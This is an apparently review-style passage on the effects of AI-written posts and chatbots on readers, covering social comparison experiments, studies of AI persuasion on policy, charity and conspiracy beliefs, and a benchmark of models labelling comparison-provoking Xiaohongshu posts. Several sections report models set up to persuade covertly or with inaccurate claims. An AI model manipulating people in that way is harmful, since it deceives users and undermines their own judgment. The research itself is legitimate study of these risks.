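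Posts about happy experiences, such as a marathon medal or a beautifully decorated cake, led students to make upward comparisons and feel inadequate. Posts about money troubles or stressful exams led to downward comparisons, but students reacted with gloom, fear or disgust. They sometimes felt empathy too, but this exhausted them emotionally. Neutral posts about science or real estate, for example, did not arouse strong emotions. Gu and colleagues call it a paradox that both positive and negative posts upset readers.

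A reader's mood can change without changing her opinion of herself, which helps explain the paradox. A student who reads about someone else's failed exam may become gloomy because she fears the same result, or because the story is sad, and still think she is doing well. Feeling gloomy after reading about someone worse off is therefore weaker evidence of damage to her self-image than feeling inadequate after reading about someone better off.

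The article reports no averages or effect sizes, and no comparison group that read something else. Gu and colleagues write that upward comparison can inspire at first but lead to jealousy or even humiliation with repeated exposure, and that the effects can become harmful as they accumulate. A week is too short to establish long-term harm, and the students' other experiences that week could have affected their mood.

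### An experiment with model-written posts

Zhao and colleagues randomly assigned 29 young adults, all active Xiaohongshu users, to read one of the three sets of seven posts that GPT-4.1 nano had written for the study. Ten participants read the upward posts, nine the downward posts and ten the neutral posts, each in random order. The study took place in a computer lab, and the researchers gave participants a cover story about its purpose.

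Participants first answered questions about their background and completed baseline measures. After each post, they rated how well off the narrator seemed compared with them and how similar the narrator was to them. They then answered questions about comparison emotions, based on Smith's typology, and about general mood, using PANAS. They learned only in the debriefing that the posts were AI-generated.

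| Measure | Result | Reported effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Narrator's standing compared with the reader's | Differed in the intended direction | Adjusted R² = 0.570 |
| Downward assimilative emotion (pity, sympathy, fear) | Average of 6.33 after downward posts, 1.85 after other posts | d = 2.53 |
| Undesirable comparison emotions | Highest after downward posts, lowest after upward posts | Partial η² = 0.52 |
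| Positive affect | Differed between groups (p = 0.007) | Partial η² = 0.314 |
| Negative affect | Differed between groups (p = 0.041) | Partial η² = 0.218 |

R² is the share of the variation in the ratings that the type of post accounts for. The adjusted version corrects for the overestimate that is typical of small samples:

adjusted R² = 1 − (1 − R²) × (n − 1) / (n − k)

Here n is the number of readers and k is the number of groups. After this correction, the type of post still accounted for 57% of the variation in perceived standing. The same formula applies to partial eta squared in this experiment because only one factor varied. With 29 readers in three groups, the correction lowers the share of variation explained by the type of post from 0.52 to 0.49 for undesirable emotions, from 0.314 to 0.26 for positive affect and from 0.218 to 0.16 for negative affect.

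The largest effect, on pity and related feelings, comes from a t-test with t(27) = 6.312. The t statistic is the difference between two averages divided by its standard error, which measures how much that difference would typically vary by chance. The 27 is the number of readers minus two, because the test compared the nine readers of downward posts with the 20 others. It is related to d by the formula

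t = d / √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

and therefore

d = t × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) = 6.312 × √(1/9 + 1/20) = 2.53

The averages give the same effect size. The standard deviations were 1.41 among readers of downward posts and 1.90 among the others, which gives a pooled standard deviation of 1.77, and (6.33 − 1.85) / 1.77 = 2.53.

An approximate standard error of d is

SE = √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂ + d² / (2(n₁ + n₂))) = √(0.161 + 0.111) = 0.52

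The 95% confidence interval, 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, runs from about 1.5 to 3.6. Even at the lower end, a randomly chosen reader of downward posts would report more of this emotion than a randomly chosen reader of the other posts about 86% of the time. The interval is only approximate because the formula assumes normally distributed scores. The standard deviation of the 20 other readers' scores was slightly larger than their average, which suggests that many scored near the bottom of the scale and a few much higher.

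### What the experiment says about harm

The experiment is good evidence that lightly edited posts by a small, cheap model can make readers see a narrator as better or worse off than themselves, and can make them feel sorry for her. Chance alone would be very unlikely to produce a result this large, even with so few participants. But pity, sympathy and fear are responses to somebody else's misfortune. Most of the downward posts described quarrels with parents, and readers can feel very sorry for a woman whose mother belittles her without changing their opinion of themselves.

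Perceived standing does not measure that opinion either. Zhao and colleagues asked about it as a manipulation check, to find out whether each post put its narrator in the intended position. Psychologists measure self-esteem by asking people how they value themselves. On the widely used Rosenberg scale, for example, respondents rate their agreement with ten statements about their own worth. The experiment's results include no measure of self-esteem, so they cannot be compared directly with the −0.21 for human-made content.

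The experiment also doesn't show that upward posts harmed anyone. Their readers reported the fewest undesirable comparison emotions of the three groups, fewer even than people who had read about weather and recipes. This seems to contradict McComb and colleagues' finding that upward content makes people feel worse than neutral content does. Perhaps cheerful travel posts are pleasant to read, or a short text without photographs hurts less than a picture of an attractive body.

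Chance could also explain the result. With ten readers in each group, the standard error of d is about 0.45. If upward posts made people feel worse by 0.27, the average that McComb and colleagues found, the upward group would still do better than the neutral group in roughly 27% of such experiments. Researchers would need about 215 readers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size, so this experiment, though large enough to detect intense pity, was far too small to detect ordinary harm from envy.

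The result is harder to interpret because Zhao and colleagues do not list the emotions they count as undesirable or report separate averages for envy and shame. If the category includes pity and fear, the high scores after downward posts partly repeat the result for downward assimilative emotion. Very low pity among readers of the upward posts could also offset an increase in their envy, so that the total would not show it.

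The results for general mood are even less specific, because Zhao and colleagues report that the groups differed but not which group had the highest positive or negative affect. The difference in negative affect is also uncertain. Doubling each p-value, a simple correction for testing both halves of PANAS, raises the p-value for negative affect from 0.041 to 0.082, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The p-value for positive affect would be 0.014, still below the threshold.

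The order of the questions may have strengthened the effects. After every post, readers had to compare themselves with the narrator before rating their comparison emotions. Someone scrolling through a feed can pass a post about a stranger's holiday without thinking about their own. The comparison question may have prompted some of the comparisons, and readers may have chosen emotions that fitted their earlier answers. All three groups answered the same questions, so this does not explain why the groups differed, but it could have made the differences larger than they would be in a feed. An experimenter could check by asking half of the participants about their emotions first.

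The experiment also had no group that read human-written posts of the same three kinds, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that it does not establish whether generated and natural posts have comparable effects. They describe the generated posts as cleaner than natural ones, which are often mixed or only hint at a comparison. Seven clearly sad posts in a row might affect readers more strongly than seven typical sad posts, whoever wrote them. Because every reader in a group saw the same seven posts, one unusually moving post could have raised the group's average.

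The last measurements came in the same session as the posts, so it is unknown whether the pity lasted beyond that session. The participants were young, active Xiaohongshu users. Zhao and colleagues warn that comparison may do more harm to users with anxiety or depressive symptoms, but they did not analyse these users separately.

### When readers know that the author is a machine

Readers in that experiment did not know about the AI until the end, but readers' beliefs about the author can change the comparison. Reich and Teeny tested this with creative work in *Does Artificial Intelligence Cause Artificial Confidence?* (2025). They showed two groups the same text or picture, telling one group that a generative AI had made it and the other that another survey participant had. The texts included a joke written by an AI and a poem by Robert Frost. Readers then rated, from 1 to 7, how strongly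 they believed they could have produced something better.

| Work | Participants | "AI" label | "Human" label | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joke | 400 | 3.71 | 3.24 | 0.27 |
| Drawing | 399 | 4.07 | 3.00 | 0.56 |
| Poem | 400 | 3.74 | 2.91 | 0.49 |
| Story | 400 | 5.00 | 3.90 | 0.67 |
| Cartoon caption | 401 | 3.77 | 3.05 | 0.45 |
| Weak or strong cartoon caption | 802 | 3.61 | 3.19 | 0.24 |
| Story, second experiment | About 400 | 5.36 | 4.37 | 0.62 |
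| Factual paragraph about rain | About 400 | 3.05 | 3.03 | 0.01 |

Readers had higher confidence when any kind of creative work was labelled as AI-made, but the label made no difference for the factual paragraph. Reich and Teeny explain this by the standard against which readers judge themselves. People tend to regard AI as less creative than a person, so they compare themselves more favourably with it. Participants rated AI and human authors as about equally good at factual writing, so the label did not lower the standard there. The ability ratings fit this explanation.

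A reader who says she could produce something better may think well of herself or badly of the joke. But Reich and Teeny also found the effect in additional studies that asked about ability without a comparison, and when participants wrote their own cartoon captions. Participants who had seen a caption labelled as AI-written rated their own as funnier (3.52 against 3.16). Three independent raters, who did not know which label each writer had seen, found no difference in quality between the two groups' captions.

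Believing that an AI had written the story also made people more willing to write one themselves. After reading it, 23.5% of this group agreed to do so, compared with 14.5% of those who thought a person had written it. Reich and Teeny did not test how long the extra confidence lasts. The main experiments also had no group that saw the work without an author label, so it is unclear whether the AI label raised confidence or the human label lowered it.

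The quality of the work mattered more than the label. Readers' confidence averaged 4.11 after a weak caption and 2.71 after a strong one. The effect size was d = 0.85, compared with 0.24 for the label. When Reich and Teeny described an author as emotionally deep or authentic, readers became less confident of their own ability, whether the author was an AI or a person. The data were collected between June 2024 and February 2025, and people who have since come to think more highly of AI writing may find the comparison with AI less flattering.

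These experiments concern skill, in which a model can outdo the reader, whereas the beach post invites her to compare her life with the narrator's. If she knows that a model invented the narrator, she may have no one to envy, because nobody had the beach trip, the grilled prawns or the indulgent manager. She could still feel worse if she takes the post as a fair picture of how other people her age live. Pity might be more likely than envy to persist after disclosure, since readers of novels feel sorry for characters they know to be invented. Zhao and colleagues could have gathered first evidence on this by repeating their emotion questions after the debriefing, but they ended the session there.

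## What the posts do to readers' emotions and opinions

A post can make a reader anxious or angry without changing her opinions. Suppose a model writes a post about contaminated tap water in a frightened tone, and a reader becomes anxious and starts to support stricter rules for the local factory. Her fear may have changed her opinion, but the news of the contamination could have changed it on its own. To find out whether the feelings caused the change, experimenters need at least two posts with the same facts in different tones.

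### News rewritten in an emotional tone

Khatiwada, Pappu and colleagues (2026) made this kind of comparison in *When AI Rewrites the News*, using a news article about American emergency managers who no longer counted on help from FEMA, the federal disaster agency. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 rewrote the article in four versions, with a neutral or highly emotional tone and either several points of view or only one. Each version had 45 American readers, and another 45 people read the original. They rated their feelings from 1 to 5.

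| Emotion | Original | Neutral, balanced | Neutral, one-sided | Emotional, balanced | Emotional, one-sided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 2.93 | 3.02 | 3.24 | 3.51 | 3.18 |
| Disgust | 2.62 | 3.07 | 2.80 | 3.36 | 3.36 |
| Resentment | 2.89 | 3.18 | 3.13 | 3.31 | 3.31 |
| Anxiety | 2.84 | 3.07 | 3.20 | 3.40 | 3.53 |
| Surprise | 3.73 | 3.56 | 3.56 | 3.82 | 3.02 |
| Happiness | 3.47 | 3.58 | 3.47 | 3.58 | 2.87 |

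Both emotional versions produced more disgust than the original, and the one-sided emotional version also produced more anxiety. The version that people read accounted for 6% of the variation in disgust and 4% in anxiety. The increase in anger could be due to chance.

The neutral versions also scored slightly higher than the original on disgust and anxiety, so rewriting alone may have had some effect. Comparing the emotional versions with the neutral ones therefore isolates the effect of tone better. On average, the emotional versions scored only about 0.4 points higher than the neutral ones on disgust and 0.3 points higher on anxiety, which are smaller differences than in the comparison with the original.

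The data may also be unreliable. Khatiwada and colleagues recruited readers through an online marketplace for small paid tasks, apparently in a separate batch for each version, so the groups may have differed from the start. They discarded 115 of 225 sets of written answers as off-topic, incoherent, AI-generated or otherwise unusable, but kept those people's ratings. Readers of the original also reported more happiness than anger, which is odd for an article about disasters and missing federal help. Careless answers usually make a real effect harder to detect, but differences between the batches could create a false one.

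The researchers asked readers how biased, trustworthy and one-sided the article seemed, but not what they thought about disaster policy, so the experiment provides little evidence about opinions. Before readers learned about the AI, their average trust in every version, including the original, was between 5.2 and 5.4 out of 7.

Khatiwada and colleagues then told readers of the four rewritten versions that a language model had changed the article, showed them the original and repeated the questions. Readers' emotions hardly changed. Their average trust fell by about a quarter of a point (d = 0.21), although a broader analysis found no reliable effect of disclosure. The researchers write in their abstract that disclosure modestly improved trust, which contradicts their own results. Because readers saw the original at the same time, the small loss of trust may have come from comparing the two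 texts rather than from learning about the AI.

### Fear, amusement and the intention to quit smoking

*Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* (Chang, Cai and Zhao, 2025) also measured beliefs and intentions. The researchers had ChatGPT 3.5 write 500-word messages about five lesser-known effects of smoking, including blindness, hip fractures and gum disease. Some messages were sombre and others were humorous. Each of 480 American smokers read one message or, in the control group, an essay on how tobacco grows. The researchers attributed the health messages either to AI or to a group of experts and creative writers.

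| Measure | Scale | Serious messages | Humorous messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear | 1 to 5 | 2.45 | 2.05 |
| Amusement | 1 to 5 | 1.44 | 1.94 |
| Arguing against the message | 1 to 5 | 2.09 | 2.36 |
| Perceived risk of the five diseases | −5 to 5 | 1.85 | 1.26 |

The model's messages produced the intended emotions in readers, with differences of about 0.3 standard deviations for fear and 0.5 for amusement. But the emotions were weak, since even the serious messages left average fear below the midpoint of the scale. The humorous messages also frightened readers more than the essay on tobacco plants did, so some of the fear came from the subject.

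Readers of the serious messages perceived more risk to themselves than readers of the humorous messages or the control group did. All the health messages covered the same five diseases, so the tone seems to have affected beliefs. This does not prove that fear caused the difference, because readers also argued less against the serious messages, and people may simply take a danger more seriously when it is described in a serious tone.

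Intentions to quit did not differ between the groups (p = 0.66). Most participants smoked every day, and a single message may be too little to change such a habit. Chang and colleagues did not contact them again, so any later effect is unknown.

Attributing a message to experts rather than to AI raised its credibility from 5.5 to 5.9 out of 7, but made no detectable difference to fear, amusement, perceived risk or intentions.

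### Emotional wording and faulty arguments

Emotional text might also influence opinions by making readers less critical. Chen, Greschner and colleagues (2025), in *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred*, tested this with short arguments that contain a fallacy, or error of reasoning. One example was the argument that ferrets must make wonderful pets because more and more people keep them. Four language models added emotion to such arguments with loaded words, a vivid image or a personal anecdote, under instructions to leave the reasoning unchanged.

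Three readers judged each of 1,000 arguments, 200 in their original form and 800 with added emotion. They chose one of five fallacies or "none", named the emotion they felt most strongly and rated how convincing the argument was. The researchers scored the choice of fallacy with F1, which combines two proportions:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Readers identified fallacies less accurately in the emotional arguments than in the original ones. Their F1 score, averaged over the fallacy categories, fell from 0.56 to 0.48, a relative drop of 14.5%. F1 is the harmonic mean of recall, the share of a fallacy's cases that readers find, and precision, the share of their labels for that fallacy that are right. For example, if readers find 6 of 10 circular arguments but also call 6 other arguments circular, recall is 0.6, precision is 0.5 and F1 is 0.55. The share of arguments in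 which readers saw any fallacy fell from about 91% to 86%.

Some of this drop may have occurred because adding emotion changed the arguments' reasoning. In a preliminary test of eight models, the original fallacy survived in only 89% of arguments. Where it did not, a reader who judged the new version correctly would be marked wrong. If readers did as well as before on the intact arguments and got none of the others right, the score would fall to roughly 0.50, which would account for most of the observed drop. The actual effect is probably smaller, because Chen and colleagues kept only the models and techniques that preserved the reasoning best. All the arguments were also faulty, so the drop could mean that readers reasoned less well or that they simply accepted more arguments of any kind.

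Adding emotion made errors harder to identify but barely made the arguments more convincing, with an average increase of 0.04 standard deviations. Most readers found most arguments unconvincing with or without emotion, and the average rating was 1.67 out of 5.

The feelings that readers reported were more strongly related to how well they detected errors. F1 was 0.53 when they felt enjoyment, 0.44 when they felt nothing, 0.34 when they felt sadness and 0.28 when they felt fear. Readers also found arguments that made them feel enjoyment, sadness or fear more convincing than the rest. But the researchers did not assign feelings at random. A reader who misses the error in an alarming argument has more reason to be afraid, so fear may be a result of poor detection as well as a cause.

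### Single messages about policy

*LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments run in late 2022 with 4,829 Americans, who rated their support for a policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading a message. GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 wrote some of the messages, and ordinary people wrote others. Control groups read about an unrelated subject, such as the history of skiing. The table shows how much more support rose among readers of the policy messages than in the control groups.

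| Policy | Messages by a model | Messages by people |
|---|---|---|
| Smoking ban in public places | 3.62 | 3.36 |
| Ban on assault weapons | 1.81 | 2.35 |
| One of four others, such as a carbon tax | 3.15 | Not tested |

These effects are small, and the differences between model-written and human-written messages could be due to chance. In the experiment on assault weapons, 94% of those who read a model's message thought a person or group of people had written it.

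Readers nevertheless thought the model-written messages came from someone better informed, more logical, less angry and less inclined to tell stories than the human authors, though about equally warm. An analysis of the wording was consistent with these impressions. The models used longer words, fewer negations and almost no "I", but the overall emotional tone did not differ detectably.

Bai and colleagues also estimated how much these impressions contributed to the change in opinion. They used mediation analysis, which multiplies a message's effect on an impression by the strength of the link between that impression and the change in opinion. By this estimate, the models gained about 0.4 points of support from seeming to use more facts and evidence, a similar amount from seeming logical, and 0.3 points from seeming less angry. Human writers gained 0.6 to 0.7 points from seeming unique and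 original. Bai and colleagues point out that these estimates are weak evidence of causes. A reader may call the author logical because she has just changed her mind.

The models were asked for a persuasive message and given no instruction about emotion, so the calm tone was their default. The experiments therefore show that a model can persuade without much emotion, but not that an emotional message would have been less persuasive.

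A later experiment, reported in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026), had 835 Americans read single texts on ten political questions. GPT-4's texts changed opinions no more than a neutral text did (d = −0.01). A small model was more persuasive with further training on persuasive arguments than without it (d = 0.30). With about 167 readers per group, the experiment could have missed an effect as large as 0.2, so the GPT-4 result does not rule out small effects like those in the earlier experiments.

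### Models against human persuaders

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies that compared models with people, including those by Bai and colleagues and by Salvi and colleagues. Across 17,422 participants, the average difference in persuasiveness was almost zero (g = 0.02, 95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.09). However, about 76% of the variation in results reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance.

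In an analysis by Hölbling and colleagues, the type of model, the subject and whether people read one message or had a conversation seemed to account for most of these differences. Conversations gave models a considerable advantage over single messages, but when the researchers considered the format alone, it made no detectable difference. They had only 12 results for five predictors, so the pattern could be accidental. GPT-3 also came out as more persuasive than GPT-4, which is hard to believe.

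Their search ended in May 2025, and newer models have done much better. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people discuss British policies by text with a human persuader or with a model, such as GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6. Half of the conversations lasted 14 minutes or more. The table shows how far participants moved towards the persuader's position on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with people who had chatted about something non-political.

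| Persuader | Change in opinion |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | 13.9 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major competition. They could choose the subjects and prepared for about eight hours on average. In the coaching, they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place. None of the 275 human persuaders had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

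The AI also did better at raising money. After a conversation, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average gift by about 7 pence, while Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21 pence.

Most of these effects faded. Hackenburg and colleagues asked 2,782 participants for their opinions again 5 to 10 months later. The AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had shrunk from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. About four and a half months after the fundraising conversations, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

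*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two survey experiments with 19,145 participants, in which recent models persuaded people more than standard campaign advertisements did. Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least.

### Emotion and information as routes to persuasion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), published in *Science*, is the largest test of how models persuade. Nearly 77,000 people talked with 19 models about 707 political issues (Vargiu and Nai, 2025, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*). The researchers randomly gave each model one of eight persuasion strategies. Arguments packed with facts and evidence changed opinions most, according to the London School of Economics in *Chatbots can influence political views new study finds*.

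Hackenburg and colleagues built on this result by instructing their models to provide information. The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while a debater wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Participants rated the limited AI about 12 points lower, out of 100, on the strength of its arguments and on how much they had learned. Their ratings of how well it understood them fell by only 7 points, and it seemed more human than the unrestricted AI.

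Across 13 groups of conversations, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasion. This figure describes group averages, so it does not show how well the number of claims predicts one person's reaction. The limit also changed length, speed and the number of claims together, so it does not isolate the effect of the claims. Still, human persuaders who relied more on stories, shared values or sympathetic listening did no better than those who relied on facts.

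Information can persuade people even when it is false. In the *Science* study, the more fact-filled arguments tended to be less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally strongly associated with persuasion, and that participants could hardly tell when a persuader was making things up. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had models argue for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans. The models could substantially raise or lower belief in the theories. Instructing a model to give only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting them.

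There is less evidence that emotion persuades. The closest evidence is from the smoking messages, where serious ones raised perceived risk more than humorous ones about the same diseases. Chen, Greschner and colleagues found that added emotion made faulty arguments only slightly more convincing. In the fundraising experiment, participants rated the AI higher than the canvassers on emotional appeal, but also on everything else they rated. The largest differences were in concrete plans to donate and small commitments that led to larger ones. The model had been instructed to explain what a donation achieves.

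On this evidence, models probably change people's opinions on policy mainly by supplying many apparent facts. Emotion may matter more for actions. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which models' effects on attitudes did not predict their effects on behaviour, and in which information-dense conversations were less effective at prompting political action. Emotion and information can also work together, since a fact about contaminated water is itself frightening. Separating their effects would require varying the number of facts and the strength of the emotion independently in the same experiment, which none of these teams did.

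The distinction between persuasion and manipulation also matters for deciding which influence is harmful. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, describes persuasion as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and manipulation as deceiving them. Emotional text can be either. Fear is a reasonable response to a post about contaminated water if the water really is contaminated, whereas a calm list of invented test results would deceive readers even though it contained no emotional language.

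### From a conversation to a post in a feed

Most of the large effects come from conversations rather than posts. In the *Science* study, conversations with GPT-4o changed opinions by 2.9 points more than a single message it had written, or 41% more. For GPT-4.5, the difference was 3.6 points, or 52%. These figures imply that the single messages moved opinions by about 7 points, roughly two thirds as much as the conversations. A single message can therefore have much of the effect of a conversation when people have agreed to read it.

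A short post has much less room for facts than a conversation, though. The AI limited to human-length replies made about 12 checkable claims over six or seven replies of 55 words each, or roughly two per reply. A post of that length can probably hold about two as well, compared with 37 in a full-speed conversation. If models persuade mainly through the quantity of information, short posts should change opinions much less. Emotion may then matter relatively more, because a post can frighten or amuse a reader in a single sentence. Nobody has yet tested this by comparing short emotional posts with short factual ones.

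In a conversation, a model can also respond to a person's objections, as GPT-4 could in the live debates, and perhaps to their physical state, which a model writing a post cannot observe. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) analysed 96 dialogues and found that people rated a chatbot about 1.4 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale when it adapted to their physiological signals without telling them. The experiment was small and did not test whether the chatbot had recognised anyone's emotions.

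*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which a language model wrote every reply, but some participants thought they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw little point in trying to persuade a machine. Readers who think a person wrote a model's post would not have this reason to hold back objections, so the effect may make chatbots more persuasive than posts disguised as human-written.

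The greatest difference is probably attention. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, divide persuasion into two steps: people first have to receive a message and then accept it. In its simplest form,

average change in a population = share of people who read the message × average change among readers

If 2% of voters read a post and it moves their opinions by 3 points, about as much as the messages by Bai and colleagues did, the average opinion of all voters moves by 0.06 points. Most experiments measure only the effect on readers, because paid participants read nearly everything researchers show them. In a feed, many people scroll past. An emotional opening might make more of them stop and read, which would increase the post's influence even if it did not make the argument more convincing.

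Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, show how much the setting matters. They gave 3,160 people access to a chatbot for eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot covertly argued against participants' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Other participants used an ordinary chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation afterwards.

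| Treatment | Change in standard deviations | Change on a two-option policy question |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert persuasion | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

Users decide what they discuss with a chatbot, so the covert arguments may not have come up often. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because people don't have to engage in openly persuasive conversations with a chatbot.

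Their result does not transfer directly to posts either. The operator of a hundred fake accounts can choose the subject and raise it every day, without waiting for users to mention it. But users can ignore those accounts more easily than an assistant they have asked for help. The total effect could be larger or smaller than one point, and an experiment in which people read a single message cannot show which.

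Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the persuasive power models show in experiments has not carried over to the real world, since there is no evidence of it there. The influence campaigns that AI companies have uncovered drew little engagement, which fits this view. But a one-point shift in public opinion would be hard to notice among everything else that changes people's minds, even if it were enough to decide a close election.

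## How well models recognise posts that provoke comparison

A platform that wanted to limit the effects of enviable or pitiable posts would first have to find them, which would require software that predicts how readers will see themselves compared with the poster. Detecting AI authorship would not be enough, because posts by people provoke comparison too. Zhao and colleagues used Xiaohongshu posts to build a benchmark for predicting these comparisons, called XHS-SCoRE (Xiaohongshu Social Comparison Reader Elicitation).

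### Labels from readers' own reactions

The 67 students who collected the posts attended eight universities in Hong Kong. All were native Chinese speakers and active users of Xiaohongshu, 85% were women, and their average age was just under 22. They browsed the platform on their own devices for seven days. Each day they had to find ten posts whose author seemed better off than themselves (upward comparison), ten whose author seemed worse off (downward) and ten that invited no clear comparison (neutral). They skipped posts that made no sense without a picture or video. The final collection holds 13,916 posts, divided almost equally among the three types.

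Each label records the immediate reaction of the one student who found the post. A majority vote would have hidden the differences between readers, but other readers may not react as that student did. To test this, two more young women from the same population labelled 210 of the posts, and they agreed with the original labels 63% to 68% of the time. When they labelled 33 posts again at least a day later, they gave the same answer in about 82% of cases.

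Random guessing would score 33%, and a program that agreed with the students as often as they agreed with each other would score 63% to 68%. A score of 100% is not achievable, because readers sometimes label the same post differently on a second reading. If a reader gives her settled view 90% of the time and otherwise picks a wrong label at random, two of her readings will match about 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, plus a small chance of the same wrong label twice). A program that always predicted each reader's settled view would then match about 90% of the labels.

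### Accuracy and neutralization

Zhao and colleagues trained three Chinese encoders on 8,350 of the posts, used 2,783 to choose between versions and kept 2,783 for the final test. They also prompted four models to classify the test posts: GPT-5, GPT-4.1 nano and the 235-billion- and 30-billion-parameter versions of the open model Qwen3. The table shows each model's overall accuracy and the share of each kind of post it labelled correctly.

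| Model | Accuracy | Upward posts | Neutral posts | Downward posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 52.1% | 41.0% | 75.2% | 40.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 49.1% | 67.0% | 52.2% | 28.2% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 46.9% | 37.9% | 63.0% | 39.7% |
| Qwen3-30B | 43.0% | 36.4% | 74.8% | 17.9% |
| Best encoder | 68.0% | 69.5% | 58.5% | 75.9% |

The best encoder agreed with the students about as often as other students did. The prompted models did much worse. For comparison, the researchers tried a rule that gives each post the most common label for its topic, so every travel post is labelled upward. This rule was right 48.9% of the time. It had the advantage of coming from the training labels, but of the prompted models, only GPT-5 beat it by more than a fraction of a point.

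GPT-5's main error was neutralization, or marking a post that provokes comparison as provoking none. It did this to 53% of upward posts and 52% of downward posts. Some neutralization is unavoidable, since the two human re-raters also did it to 20% of upward and 17% of downward posts. The encoder's rates were close to the human rates, at 19% and 15%.

GPT-5 gave the correct direction for 86% of the upward and downward posts that it did not label neutral, compared with 87% for the encoder. Its weakness on these posts is therefore almost entirely in detecting that there is a comparison.

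Qwen3-235B made a different error, labelling 26% of the downward posts as upward, nearly as many as it correctly labelled downward. It recognised two thirds of the upward posts. In Zhao and colleagues' figures, downward posts were harder for the two Qwen models, but each of the two OpenAI models recognised both kinds about equally well. The figures therefore don't support their statement that downward posts were consistently harder for prompted models.

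It is unclear why Qwen confused the directions of comparison. It may have relied on cheerful wording, as in the post by the woman who blocked her mother and wished her readers the same freedom. It may also have classified the comparison from the narrator's point of view instead of the reader's. A platform that used this model to monitor its feed would overestimate how many posts could provoke envy and underestimate how many could provoke pity.

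Models show similar differences on other tasks. *MultiSoc-4D* (2026) compares human and model labels for the tone of 500 Bengali social-media posts. Human annotators labelled 316 of the posts neutral. ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok overused that label, each applying it to between 446 and 470 posts, while Claude applied it to only 173 and labelled far more posts negative than the human annotators did.

### Four kinds of prompt

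Zhao and colleagues tried four prompts to see whether a different instruction would help. The basic prompt defined the three labels and included little about the reader beyond an age range. The persona prompt described the reader as a female student in Hong Kong who grew up in mainland China and was better off than average. A third prompt added six labelled example posts. The cue prompt listed the features that the keyword analysis had found to be typical of each label.

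The table shows how many of the posts that provoke comparison each model marked as neutral, averaged over the two directions.

| Prompt | GPT-5 | Qwen3-235B | GPT-4.1 nano | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 53% | 38% | 52% | 61% |
| Persona | 57% | 59% | 73% | 43% |
| Examples | 52% | 47% | 67% | 34% |
| Cues | 27% | 24% | 63% | 23% |

Most of these differences are too large to be random variation. When the researchers repeated the basic prompt, the models gave 91% to 97% of the posts the same label as before.

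The persona prompt increased neutralization in three of the four models. Its description of the neutral category was longer than the basic prompt's, which may have encouraged the models to choose that category. The cue prompt reduced neutralization sharply in every model except GPT-4.1 nano. Zhao and colleagues regard this prompt as a diagnostic test rather than an ordinary prompt, because writing it requires first analysing thousands of labelled posts to find the cues.

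With the cue prompt, GPT-5 missed half as many comparisons as before, but its F1, averaged over the three labels, rose only slightly, from 51.8 to 55.1 out of 100. The encoder scored 67.9.

### Threshold and discrimination

A model can miss fewer comparison-provoking posts either by distinguishing them better from neutral ones or by calling fewer posts neutral. Telling the two explanations apart requires both the hit rate (the share of comparison-provoking posts that the model flags as upward or downward) and the false-alarm rate (the share of neutral posts that it flags).

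Imagine that a model gives every post a score for how strongly it invites comparison and flags those above a threshold. A lower threshold raises the hit rate and the false-alarm rate together. The model's ability to discriminate is the distance between the average scores of the two kinds of post, measured in standard deviations. Psychologists call this distance d′ (d-prime) and estimate it as

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

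The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. With the basic prompt, GPT-5 flagged 47.5% of comparison-provoking posts and 24.8% of neutral ones:

d′ = z(0.475) − z(0.248) = −0.06 − (−0.68) = 0.62

For the encoder, the rates were 83.2% and 41.5%:

d′ = z(0.832) − z(0.415) = 0.96 − (−0.21) = 1.17

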